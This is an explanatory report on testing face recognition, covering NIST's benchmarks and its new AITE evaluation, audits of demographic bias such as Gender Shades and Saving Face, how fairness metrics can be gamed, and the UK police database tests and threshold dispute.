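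The best algorithms can match some very difficult pictures. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with other photographs of himself, using ten algorithms. His portrait came first with a high score in searches with a 2014 photograph of his head turned 90 degrees and a 2007 photograph of his head tipped 55 degrees. With the hardest pictures, one search didn't find him in the first 50 places, and in another only one algorithm found him, in 15th place. He chose the photographs himself and they show only one man, so they can't give an error rate, but they suggest that a picture outside the recommended range can sometimes be useful.

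#### Gallery size

The Oxford researchers say that even a gallery of 12 million is too small, because some systems search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. Size matters because, at the same threshold, a gallery 20 times larger has 20 times as many expected false matches. The system's owner can raise the threshold to prevent this, but will then miss more people who are in the gallery.

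This criticism applies only to very large searches. A shop with a watchlist of 500 people has a much easier task in this respect than NIST's mugshot search, even if its camera pictures are worse. A NIST score can therefore understate or overstate the accuracy a customer will get, depending on the size of the customer's gallery.

#### The people in the pictures

The third reason is that test images may not represent the people a system will be used on. NIST itself found in 2019 that accuracy varied between demographic groups for most of the algorithms it examined. However, Canmetin and colleagues' detailed example is the shortage of children in a British test of police systems, which is weaker evidence about NIST's images.

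#### Tests closer to real use

NIST has a separate test for video. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes footage taken from more than 300 metres away, where moving air can blur the picture, and from cameras high above the ground. The test also includes footage of crowded places such as airports, and recordings like those a shop camera might make of a crime. This addresses much of the criticism about image quality, but only for buyers who look at these results instead of the better-known rankings.

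Developers could submit one algorithm in the first round of the video test. NIST then sent them report cards, and they could submit up to two more in a second round. The second round helps NIST measure what the technology can do after some adjustment. The first round is a better guide for a buyer who wants to know how a product will perform in a new place, because developers had not yet seen any results.

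Other tests cover the cameras and procedures around an algorithm. The US Department of Homeland Security runs the Biometric Technology Rally, which Biometric Update describes as a simulated field test of whole systems. Such a test can reveal problems that NIST's usual procedure can't, such as a camera that takes bad pictures of people who don't stop walking. But it can't reproduce every customer's lighting, staff and visitors, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the system will work well for a particular customer either.

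### NIST's position

NIST says that it tests algorithms and doesn't certify products. Grother's slides list absolute and relative performance as the purposes of the benchmarks, and exclude certification and procurement. Under the participation agreement, NIST has no obligation to give participants special consideration for future contracts. NIST likewise says its fingerprint test covers the algorithms at the core of an identification system, "not the system itself".

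The distinction matters most when a person makes the final decision. In a police investigation, a false accusation can depend on the camera, the algorithm, the gallery and the officer who compares the faces. Grother writes that the system's false alarm rate depends on both the algorithm and the human reviewer. A better algorithm can reduce the mistakes that reach the officer, but a NIST ranking doesn't measure whether the officer will spot the rest.

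This answers the Oxford researchers' criticism only in part. NIST can reasonably refuse responsibility for claims it never made, and testing algorithms under the same conditions is useful to both developers and buyers. But many contracts require a NIST evaluation, so in practice it often serves as a kind of certificate. The required note about endorsement probably does little to change this. Buyers can still use the ranking sensibly by shortlisting products in the category closest to their own use, then testing them with their own cameras and staff.

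### AITE: hidden tests for general AI models

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which extends hidden-data testing to AI models in general. NIST's road map (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute a private dataset and a task, and learn how well leading models do on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data.

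This arrangement could reduce the cost of writing new items. A hospital or laboratory may already have data that it doesn't want to publish, and NIST can turn that data into a test without releasing it. The agency hopes to eventually have hundreds of tasks and datasets.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tasks. In each one, the model receives text and an image and answers in text.

| Field | What the task prepares for | Test items | How NIST scores it |
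|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum devices | Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons | 641 | Average squared error |
| Human genetics | Checking differences between a person's DNA and a reference genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | A cost based on detection errors |

The genetics test is large enough to measure fairly small differences. If a model gets 10% of the 10,000 items wrong, and the items are independent, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. The quantum test is much smaller, so a developer could gain more from luck by making repeated attempts.

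Some of the rules resemble those for face recognition. Participants must sign an agreement, NIST tests models in the order it receives them, and it publishes the results of every submitted system with the organisation's name. The leaderboard will also show how uncertain each score is. In its *AITE FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. The road map doesn't mention a four-month wait or any other limit on attempts, although the more detailed participation agreement could set one.

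The two tracks also create a risk that the face recognition tests largely avoid. A data provider knows its own test items, so it would have an advantage if it also submitted a model, and it could give a developer the same advantage by sharing the items. NIST could reduce this risk by naming the providers and excluding each provider's models from the ranking for its own tasks.

The leading AI companies may be less willing than face recognition companies to hand over their software, and testing a model on its developer's servers risks the leaks described earlier. NIST's promise of confidentiality may persuade some companies to submit a copy, but their most advanced models are far more valuable than a typical face recognition algorithm and need much more computing power to run.

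NIST scheduled testing for its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* to start in August 2026. At launch, the programme had results for only one model, an open-source system from autumn 2025 that NIST listed as "Example Model 1". NIST planned to accept very few outside models and tests in the first phase while it worked out the procedure. It also warned against expecting similar performance on other data and tasks, since three tests are far too few to rank AI models in general.

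## Testing face recognition for demographic bias

NIST's main accuracy rankings combine results for everyone pictured, so an algorithm can rank high while making far more mistakes with some groups than with others. Researchers use the term "demographic differential" for a difference in error rates between groups, for example by sex, age or skin tone. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, this term is more precise than "bias", which has other meanings in fields such as statistics and electrical engineering.

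### How to measure a demographic differential

The tester chooses the groups, tests them all at the same threshold, and reports both error rates for each group. An overall rate can hide a large gap. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people in group A and 1 in 1,000 in group B. If group B supplies a tenth of the comparisons, the overall false match rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019

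or 1.9 in 10,000. A buyer who sees only this figure can't tell that the true rate for group B is more than five times higher.

Testers often lack reliable information about who belongs to which group. NIST's visa photos come with the person's sex, age and country of birth, but not their ethnicity. NIST therefore uses region of birth instead, choosing countries with little recent migration from other continents, such as Poland and Nigeria. Many academic testers have software guess the group from the photo. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows that the audit is only as reliable as these guesses. In the example above, suppose both groups supply the same number of comparisons and the software puts a tenth of each group's comparisons in the wrong group. The measured rates would be 1.9 and 9.1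 in 10,000, so a tenfold gap would look less than fivefold.

Almost any algorithm can tell a young man from an old woman, so random pairs of people make false matches look rare. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites a study of a leading commercial algorithm in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race raised the false match rate about a hundredfold. NIST's demographic tables for verification use pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Such pairs are also closer to real fraud, since an impostor would probably choose the passport of someone similar.

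A passport gate usually can't change its threshold according to who is standing in front of it, yet many academic studies set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose that at a single threshold, the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for group A and 1 in 1,000 for group B. A tester then raises the threshold for group B alone until its rate also falls to 1 in 10,000, and reports false non-match rates of 1.0% for group A and 1.2% for group B. The algorithm looks almost equally good for both groups, but at a real gate using the original threshold for everyone, false matches would still be ten times as common in group B. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) calls results from separate thresholds overly optimistic and follows the international standard, which recommends one threshold for all groups.

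The harm from a false match or a false non-match depends on how the system is used. At a passport gate, a false match mainly threatens security, but in a search for people who have been deported, it could lead officers to detain a legitimate visitor. An algorithm can also have a higher rate of one error and a lower rate of the other for the same group, so reporting only one rate can mislead.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

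The audits that made demographic differentials a public issue tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, not face recognition. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested such software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. Their test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contained photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin type. Across the three companies' products, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

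Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 to see whether naming the companies had made a difference. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. For Kairos, a smaller company, the figures were 6.60% and 22.50%. Publicity therefore seems to have reduced the named companies' errors, but two companies are a small comparison group. Nobody had measured their software on this test before, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, so some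 of their gain could have come from overfitting to it.

#### The objection that this was not face recognition

Amazon objected in 2019 that gender classification and face recognition are different technologies. Grother and colleagues at NIST, who had no commercial stake, made the same point about *Gender Shades* and its sequel. Gender classification sorts a single photograph into a category, whereas face recognition compares two, so it could correctly match a woman to her passport photo even if a gender classifier labelled her as a man.

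The objection is correct, and journalists and campaigners who cited the audits as proof that face recognition was biased went beyond the evidence. But the audits gave good reason to test it for bias. Grother and colleagues called them a "cautionary tale" because they showed that a person's demographic group could strongly affect the results of software that processes faces, and that results differed widely between developers. Their own study found large differences between demographic groups in face recognition itself.

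### "Saving Face": small gaps on the audited task

*Actionable Auditing* showed improvement on one task. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) asked whether companies had also improved on tasks that nobody had audited. They built a test set, CelebSET, from photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 in each of four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Each celebrity appears in 20 photographs, smiling in ten of them.

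In October 2019, they ran software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on five tasks. Microsoft had been named in *Gender Shades* and Amazon in *Actionable Auditing*, but neither audit had included Clarifai. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the four groups, in percentage points. An age estimate counted as correct if it was within eight years.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
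|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Celebrity's name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each group has 400 photographs, so one photograph is worth 0.25 percentage points. On gender, Microsoft's gap was one photograph and Amazon's was two. On age, both companies' gaps exceeded 115 photographs. All three companies did worst on darker-skinned women for gender, age and names.

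Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the task being audited. The improvement in gender classification still looks real, because it held up on new faces. Amazon's software had misjudged the gender of nearly a third of the darker-skinned women in the 2018 test, but on the celebrity photographs in CelebSET it was right 99.75% of the time across all groups. Those photographs may be easier to classify, but Clarifai's software got only 85.97% of them right.

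#### Other explanations for the gap on age

Guessing age is harder than guessing gender, and a task with more errors leaves room for a larger gap. Microsoft's software made one gender error in 1,600 photographs, so its gap on that task could not have exceeded 0.25 points. On age it was wrong about a quarter of the time. But a harder task doesn't guarantee a large gap, since Clarifai had the lowest accuracy on age, 55.24%, and also the smallest gap.

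The groups also differed in age. Microsoft's best group, lighter-skinned women, averaged 32 years old, and its worst, darker-skinned women, averaged 37, which may explain part of the gap between them. Age is a weaker explanation for Amazon, whose best group, lighter-skinned men, averaged 39. The researchers calculated each person's age from their date of birth and the date on the photograph, so wrongly dated photographs could also have affected some groups more than others.

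With only 20 people in each group, chance could have a large effect on the results. A system that misjudges someone's age in one photograph will probably misjudge it in others, so 400 photographs of 20 people contain much less information than photographs of 400 people. If accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 30 points, the best and worst of the four groups would differ by about 14 points on average even if the software were equally good for all of them. Under that assumption, gaps of 29 points would still be unusual, but Clarifai's 19.10-point gap on gender could more easily be chance. However, its pattern matches the earlier audits, which makes chance less likely.

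Nobody had measured the gap on age before 2019. It may have been larger in earlier versions, in which case the companies had made progress on age too, though less.

"Saving Face" is therefore good evidence that a small gap on one task is a poor guide to the gaps on others, but weaker evidence that Microsoft and Amazon neglected age because auditors had looked only at gender. It is sensible for a company to fix the task that an audit has criticised, but presenting the better gender score as evidence that its face software is fair in general is gaming.

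Companies can also respond to an audit by making the next one harder. IBM removed face recognition from its publicly available service in September 2019, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall. Raji and colleagues accept that withdrawing a flawed product can be right, but point out that business customers may keep using it after outsiders can no longer test it.

### NIST's results for face recognition itself

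In a much larger study than these audits, Grother and colleagues (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In the verification tests, false matches were two to five times as common among women as among men, and also more common among children and the elderly. On mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians.

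False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and which groups had higher rates depended on the pictures. Black people had the lowest rates on mugshots, but on the poorer-quality border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Better photography may therefore reduce false non-matches, but the gaps in false match rates appeared even with good photographs.

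Grother and colleagues did not try to establish the causes, but one result suggests that training data is one of them. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. An algorithm trained mostly on one population probably gets better at telling people from that population apart.

The ranking method may also have contributed. According to the study, developers entering NIST's tests have a strong incentive to reduce false non-matches overall, because that raises their rank. They had less to gain from equalising false match rates, even though NIST had been sending verification developers data on demographic differentials since 2017.

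#### The reply that the best algorithms are nearly equal

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* said that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups, which cast doubt on claims of inherent bias. NIST's study used that word for false positives in some one-to-many search algorithms, including those from Idemia, NEC and Toshiba. Their results showed that large gaps are not inevitable. But most of the verification algorithms had clear differences between groups, so a buyer could not assume that an accurate product would be free of them.

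Later verification results confirm that high overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyses NIST's data from March 2025. The best-performing algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 15,000 pairs of East European men aged 35 to 50, but about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, a rate 358 times as high by the unrounded figures. Among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for East Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

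Some of these gaps may be larger than the true differences. A narrow group has fewer photographs, so its error rate is less certain, and comparing the best group with the worst can exaggerate the gap. Countries may also differ in the cameras they use and in how often they attach the wrong name to a photograph. The report cites Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, who said that in practice his company finds error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of only about 1.5. He has a commercial interest, and the report gives no data for his figure, which may also describe different groups and conditions.

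Algorithms differed widely in NIST's search results from December 2025. One algorithm's false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. Part of this gap came from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women, so the algorithm had about 3.4 times as many chances to find a wrong match for an East Asian woman. Another algorithm's rate was 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women, even though the gallery held only 10,675 West African women. With a third algorithm, no group of women had more than three times the East European rate.

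Repeated testing has helped some companies more than others. The Federation of American Scientists looked at companies that had submitted at least four versions to NIST's verification test. Some had greatly reduced the ratio of error rates between groups within two or three years, while others had kept the same ratio or increased it. The absolute gaps generally shrank because the algorithms made fewer errors overall. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leaders in verification had changed but the disparities remained.

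### How to improve a bias score without reducing bias

Companies have begun to advertise their results on demographic differentials. In August 2026, *IDEMIA Public Security reinforces leadership in trusted biometrics* claimed a place in the "Top Tier in Fairness" based on NIST's search test. Such a claim depends on which groups, threshold and measure the company uses, and it can choose the ones that flatter its result.

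#### Choosing the groups

When NIST divided people by region, age and sex, the false match rates of the best verification algorithm of March 2025 differed between groups by a factor of 358. When it divided them by region alone, the rate for West Africans was 17.42 times the rate for East Europeans. A company could truthfully advertise either figure for the same algorithm. Broad groups hide the error rates of people who belong to more than one badly served group, while very narrow groups give unreliable estimates.

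A company's software can also do well on the tested groups and badly on others. Raji and colleagues balanced CelebSET by gender and skin type but not by age, so software could score well and still work badly on older people. The dataset also had no pictures of young children, because the law restricts publishing them, and it had no category for people who are neither male nor female. In 2018 a face check locked some transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, a failure that a test comparing only men with women could easily miss.

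#### Choosing the threshold

A small test run at a very strict threshold can miss a gap between groups. Suppose the actual rate of false matches is one in a million for one group and ten in a million for another. A test with 10,000 comparisons per group would probably find no false matches in either, and the company could report that it had found no difference. NIST avoids this problem by using more than a billion pairs of different people.

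A dispute between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The ACLU reported that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots of other people, and that a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, while its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. It also said that the mugshots may have included a disproportionate number of people of colour, which would make false matches with them more likely. The ACLU answered that an inaccurate default setting was dangerous. Amazon was right that the test did not show how the software performs at 99%, but the result was relevant to any customer who left the setting unchanged. Publishing error rates at both thresholds would have resolved most of the dispute.

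#### Choosing the measure

One simple measure divides the worst group's false match rate by the best group's. NIST also publishes two measures that ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard from 2024, requires. One divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates, which for four groups is the fourth root of their product. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

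Gini = average difference between two groups' rates / (2 × average rate)

It is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when one group has all the errors. The invented example below gives the number of false matches per million comparisons for each of four equally large groups.

| Version | A | B | C | D | Worst / best | Worst / geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 16 | 4.8 | 0.68 |
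| Group D improved | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| Groups A and B made worse | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.43 |
| All rates halved | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 16 | 4.8 | 0.68 |

Making the software worse for groups A and B helps nobody, yet it gives the best result on two of the three measures and ties for the best on the third. None of the measures changes when every error rate is halved, even though that helps everyone. A developer could therefore improve its fairness score by making the software worse for the groups it serves best.

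None of the audits above reports a developer doing this, and NIST's method would discourage it. Because NIST compares algorithms at the same overall false match rate, extra false matches in groups A and B would require a higher threshold. The algorithm would then miss more true matches and fall in the accuracy ranking. NIST's verification table also lists the best and worst groups' rates beside their ratio, so a reader can see whether the best-served group has lost accuracy.

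A measure that combines both error rates can hide a gap in a different way. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes several, starting with the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which uses the largest difference between groups on each error rate. With equal weights, the formula is

1 − ½ × (largest difference in false match rates + largest difference in false non-match rates)

A perfect score is 1. Suppose two groups have false match rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and false non-match rates of 1% and 2%. The score is 1 − ½ × (0.0009 + 0.01) = 0.995, which looks almost perfect. The tenfold gap in false match rates lowers the score by less than 0.0005 because false matches are much rarer than false non-matches. Howard (2022) found this difference in scale to be a problem after studying how such measures behave on real error rates. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face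 Recognition Algorithms* (2022) compared two proposed measures on results from 126 algorithms and suggested criteria for making such scores easier to interpret.

#### What the 2026 research adds

Two works from 2026 argue that no single measure is enough. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tested two face recognition models and reported substantial disagreement between measures, using an index designed for the purpose. This is weak evidence about demographic bias because the people were grouped by the first letters of their names, which had nothing to do with sex, age or ethnicity. In the paper's main example, all three measures also ranked the four groups the same way. The index may have counted this as disagreement because high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad, and the published formula does not reverse either scale.

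The other comes from Fime, a company that tests products for businesses. *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* compares 19 measures and concludes that the right one depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, also reports that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. The table above is enough to establish the basic point, since two of its measures give a better score to a version that is worse for half the people and no better for anyone.

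The ISO standard (ISO/IEC, 2024) limits the choices testers can make but leaves some open. It covers how to choose groups, set a threshold, calculate uncertainty and report the results. Methods for combining the results into one score appear only in an optional annex. The standard also excludes software that estimates gender or age, so it doesn't cover the tasks on which "Saving Face" found its largest gaps.

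A company that wants to show its software is fair should publish a table with both error rates for every group, the threshold, and the number of people and comparisons. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Public and hidden test faces

Raji and colleagues built CelebSET from an existing online collection of photographs, and expected it to become obsolete as companies trained on the same pictures. A company could also improve its score by training on more photographs of the same 80 people, without making its system fairer to anyone else.

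Public test sets can also give conflicting results. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that the false match rate for Black faces was 0.72 times the average for all groups on BFW and 1.63 times the average on RFW, both collections of real photographs. A company that could choose between them might therefore report that its software was either better or worse than average for Black people.

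Companies can't pick a convenient test set when NIST runs the test on its hidden images, but outsiders can't check NIST's records for errors that might explain a gap between demographic groups. In the gallery for NIST's demographic search test, about 0.2% of people have their sex recorded differently across photographs, because of either typing errors or a change in how the person described themselves.

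#### The privacy cost

Testing fairness requires many faces from groups that are scarce in existing collections, so those groups bear more of the privacy risk. CelebSET was drawn from a collection of 338,896 photographs labelled as showing white people and 29,613 labelled as showing Black people. It included 800 from each group, so by these counts a photograph of a Black person was about 11 times as likely to end up in the test. Raji and colleagues say it was only twice as likely, but they also conclude that the privacy risk falls more heavily on underrepresented groups.

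The celebrities had not agreed to take part, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them. Letting people withdraw later would have changed the test set, making old and new scores harder to compare. Ordinary people have had even less say. To build a dataset meant to represent a wider range of faces, IBM used photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them. Another company made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to the faces of millions of citizens.

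A hidden test set reduces the risk that strangers will copy the photographs, but doesn't solve the problem of consent. The people in NIST's tests were photographed for a visa, at a border or after an arrest, and few of them could easily have refused. It would be fairer to pay volunteers, explain how the tester will use their photographs, and keep the photographs private. This would cost much more, and the volunteers might not represent the wider population.

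Computer-generated faces could avoid some of these problems. The study that compared BFW and RFW also tested whether the groups with high false match rates on artificial faces had high rates among real people. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.75 on edited photographs (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.93) and 0.57 on stills from security cameras. Artificial faces may therefore be useful as an early warning, but they can't yet replace real ones for measuring the size of a gap.

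Keeping the faces secret also doesn't stop companies from improving their software only on the task they expect auditors to test. An auditor could publish a list of tasks, choose one or two each year, and announce the choice only after companies had submitted their software. Companies would then have a reason to improve on every task on the list.

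## Auditing the system that is actually in use

An audit can test the system that police actually use, because an algorithm with a good benchmark score may still give poor results in a police station. The auditor runs the installed version at the threshold police use, on images like those it will process, and can also check how staff handle the results.

The UK's Police National Database, a well-documented case, holds about 19 million photographs taken in police custody, and forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month. In December 2025 the government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a measurement institute, of the software behind those searches and its planned replacement. NPL tested only the algorithms. A year later, police inspectors looked at how officers used the search results.

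### The software police were using

After a crime, an officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a street camera, a doorbell or social media. The software lists the most similar custody photographs, and a trained operator and then an investigator review them. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the first test, police used an algorithm from the company Cognitec and last upgraded it in 2021. That version was therefore about four years old when the results came out.

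The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the test worked:

1. The Metropolitan Police had photographed 401 volunteers in 2022 to test another company's algorithm. They were actors, extras and police cadets, aged 12 to 76. The pictures included custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera photographs, and selfies.
2. NPL built a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men.
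3. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portraits were in the gallery, and counted how often the software found them.
4. It ran 3,914 searches for volunteers after removing their portraits, and counted how often the software still returned someone above the threshold.

The last count gives the false positive rate, which is a share of searches. A false match rate is a share of comparisons between two faces, so readers can't compare the two rates directly.

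With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns a list, even if the person isn't in the gallery. The table shows the results at five thresholds. All figures are percentages, and the groups refer to the person in the uploaded picture.

| Threshold | Found when present | False positives, all | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
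|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

The size of the bias depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.85, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.75, more than a third of searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the gallery returned at least one wrong person, compared with about 3% for a white woman.

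The size of the disparity also depends on how we measure it. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 99 times the rate for white women. At 0.70 it was only about five times as high, but the difference between the rates grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio of 99 is very uncertain because the white women's rate of 0.1% is consistent with a single false positive in roughly 800 searches. The difference is not in doubt, since the standard error for Black women was 2.6 points.

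Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created a gap in correct matches between racial groups. The software then found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. A missed match rarely harms the person in the picture, but it may matter to the victim of the crime.

A false positive mainly affects the innocent person whose custody photograph comes up. NPL estimated who these people would be at a threshold of 0.70 if the uploaded pictures followed national arrest figures. Asian men would make up 27% of the top wrong candidates but only about 7% of arrests in the six groups. Black women would make up 9% of the wrong candidates and 1% of arrests, and white men 29% of the wrong candidates and 69% of arrests. NPL rightly points out that the mix of people police search for can affect these shares more than the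 algorithm's bias does, but with this mix the risk still falls very unevenly.

We can't use these rates to estimate how many wrong people real searches return, because the national database is about 100 times larger than the test gallery and has a different mix of people. If that mix matches the arrest figures, the database holds about 190,000 pictures of Black women, six times as many as the test gallery, and 13 million of white men, about 440 times as many. Larger galleries produce more false matches, so the real rates at any given threshold are probably much higher than in the test, and the ratios between groups could be quite different.

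### The planned replacement

The Home Office chose an algorithm from the French company Idemia in an open competition. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers. The right person came first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between these scores gave no errors for any group. Lower thresholds produced the following false positive rates, again in percent.

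| Threshold | All | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,052 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2,343 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2,212 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 2,010 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 1,860 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

As in NIST's tests, we can compare the two algorithms where their overall error rates are similar. Black women's error rate was 12 times white women's with Cognitec's algorithm, at an overall rate of 13.1%, and twice white women's with Idemia's, at an overall rate of 10%. Idemia's algorithm, the replacement, is clearly better on this test.

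The perfect result is less reliable than it looks. NPL excluded comparisons between two volunteers who were identical twins, whose pictures scored as high as two pictures of one person. It also used the same searches to find the error-free range and to report no errors within it. In a gallery of 19 million, the best wrong match would probably score above 3,051, while a blurred street-camera picture could lower a correct match's score below 3,981. If those scores overlapped, no threshold would avoid both kinds of error.

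The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test correctly says that the algorithm shows no significant difference between groups at some settings. A spokesperson later told journalists that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", without mentioning that this depends on the setting. At a threshold of 7,727, NPL found that the algorithm recognised 97.4% of Asian volunteers but 92.5% of Black volunteers, a significant difference.

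### The dispute over the threshold

The police already knew about the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women and differences between racial groups. Police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

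According to the council's documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. These figures don't show how many of the matches were correct. On NPL's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of true matches found by only about seven percentage points, so many of the lost leads may have been wrong. But true matches usually score lower on poor pictures, so the change may have removed many correct leads too. Police could have checked how many correct leads were lost by rerunning solved cases at both thresholds.

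The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office says in its summary that, at the police's setting, the software finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99% of searches. In NPL's table, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The Home Office also says that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". A reader would hardly guess that these circumstances probably included the setting in everyday use.

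The police's main defence is that a match is only a lead. The Home Office said an operator and an investigator must check every match and look for other evidence before anyone acts on it. It also said it had bought a new algorithm, that police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake.

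This defence depends on officers noticing the errors, and NPL had not tested whether they do. HMICFRS published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that some investigators did not know that a match needed further enquiries before they acted on it. Others did not always make enough enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the match. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The human check is therefore a safeguard, but it is not reliable enough to make the threshold unimportant.

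The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only shortly before publication. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

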